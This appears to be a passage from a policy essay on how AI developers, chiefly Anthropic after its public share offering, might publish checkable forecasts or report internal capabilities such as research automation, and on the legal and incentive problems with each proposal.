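Greenblatt wants Anthropic to forecast the next 3 to 12 months in terms that anyone can check, such as which software tasks AI will do alone and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. He worried that his own criticism of the code forecast would teach executives to avoid specific predictions, so he promised to make a special effort to praise executives who make them.

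However, praise from researchers is a weaker incentive than a share price, and a company could earn it easily by forecasting things that its internal model can already do. It would help to ask companies for probabilities on a list of questions that someone else has written. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it can attach warnings to a new forecast and use the safe harbour, so its lawyers have less reason to object to publishing one than they had in October.

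Rose has urged the commission to reconsider excluding initial public offerings from the legal protection for forecasts. Ending the exclusion would let companies publish projections when investors most want them. The objection is that buyers in a first offering know the least about a company while its owners have the most to gain. Because a forecast needs to meet only one of the conditions for protection, a literal reading protects a forecast with good enough warnings even if the speaker knew it was false.

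Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, proposes a second prospectus describing the risks to everyone else. It would at least reach the right audience, but the IPO filing gives no reason to think that longer disclosures are more candid. A company that feared lawsuits over the second prospectus would probably have the same lawyers write it in the same style.

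Other proposals would make companies report the capabilities they already have, instead of relying on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers use a standard method to measure how much of their own research is automated, and share the data with regulators or a trusted outside body. They doubt that any company will go first, so they suggest joint commitments or an agreement arranged by government. Amodei's November principles include testing, audits and evaluators with the same access as employees. With such reports, outsiders would have learned about Mythos in February 2026 instead of late March.

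One argument against requiring developers to report on unreleased models is that a detailed report would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most useful, and a legal duty to report would probably include a similar right to redact. Companies could also manipulate the figures they had to report. If they had to report what share of research AI performs, they could change the figure substantially by deciding what counts as a task, as the argument over "90 percent of the code" showed. A company that had to report every internal test might also run fewer of them.
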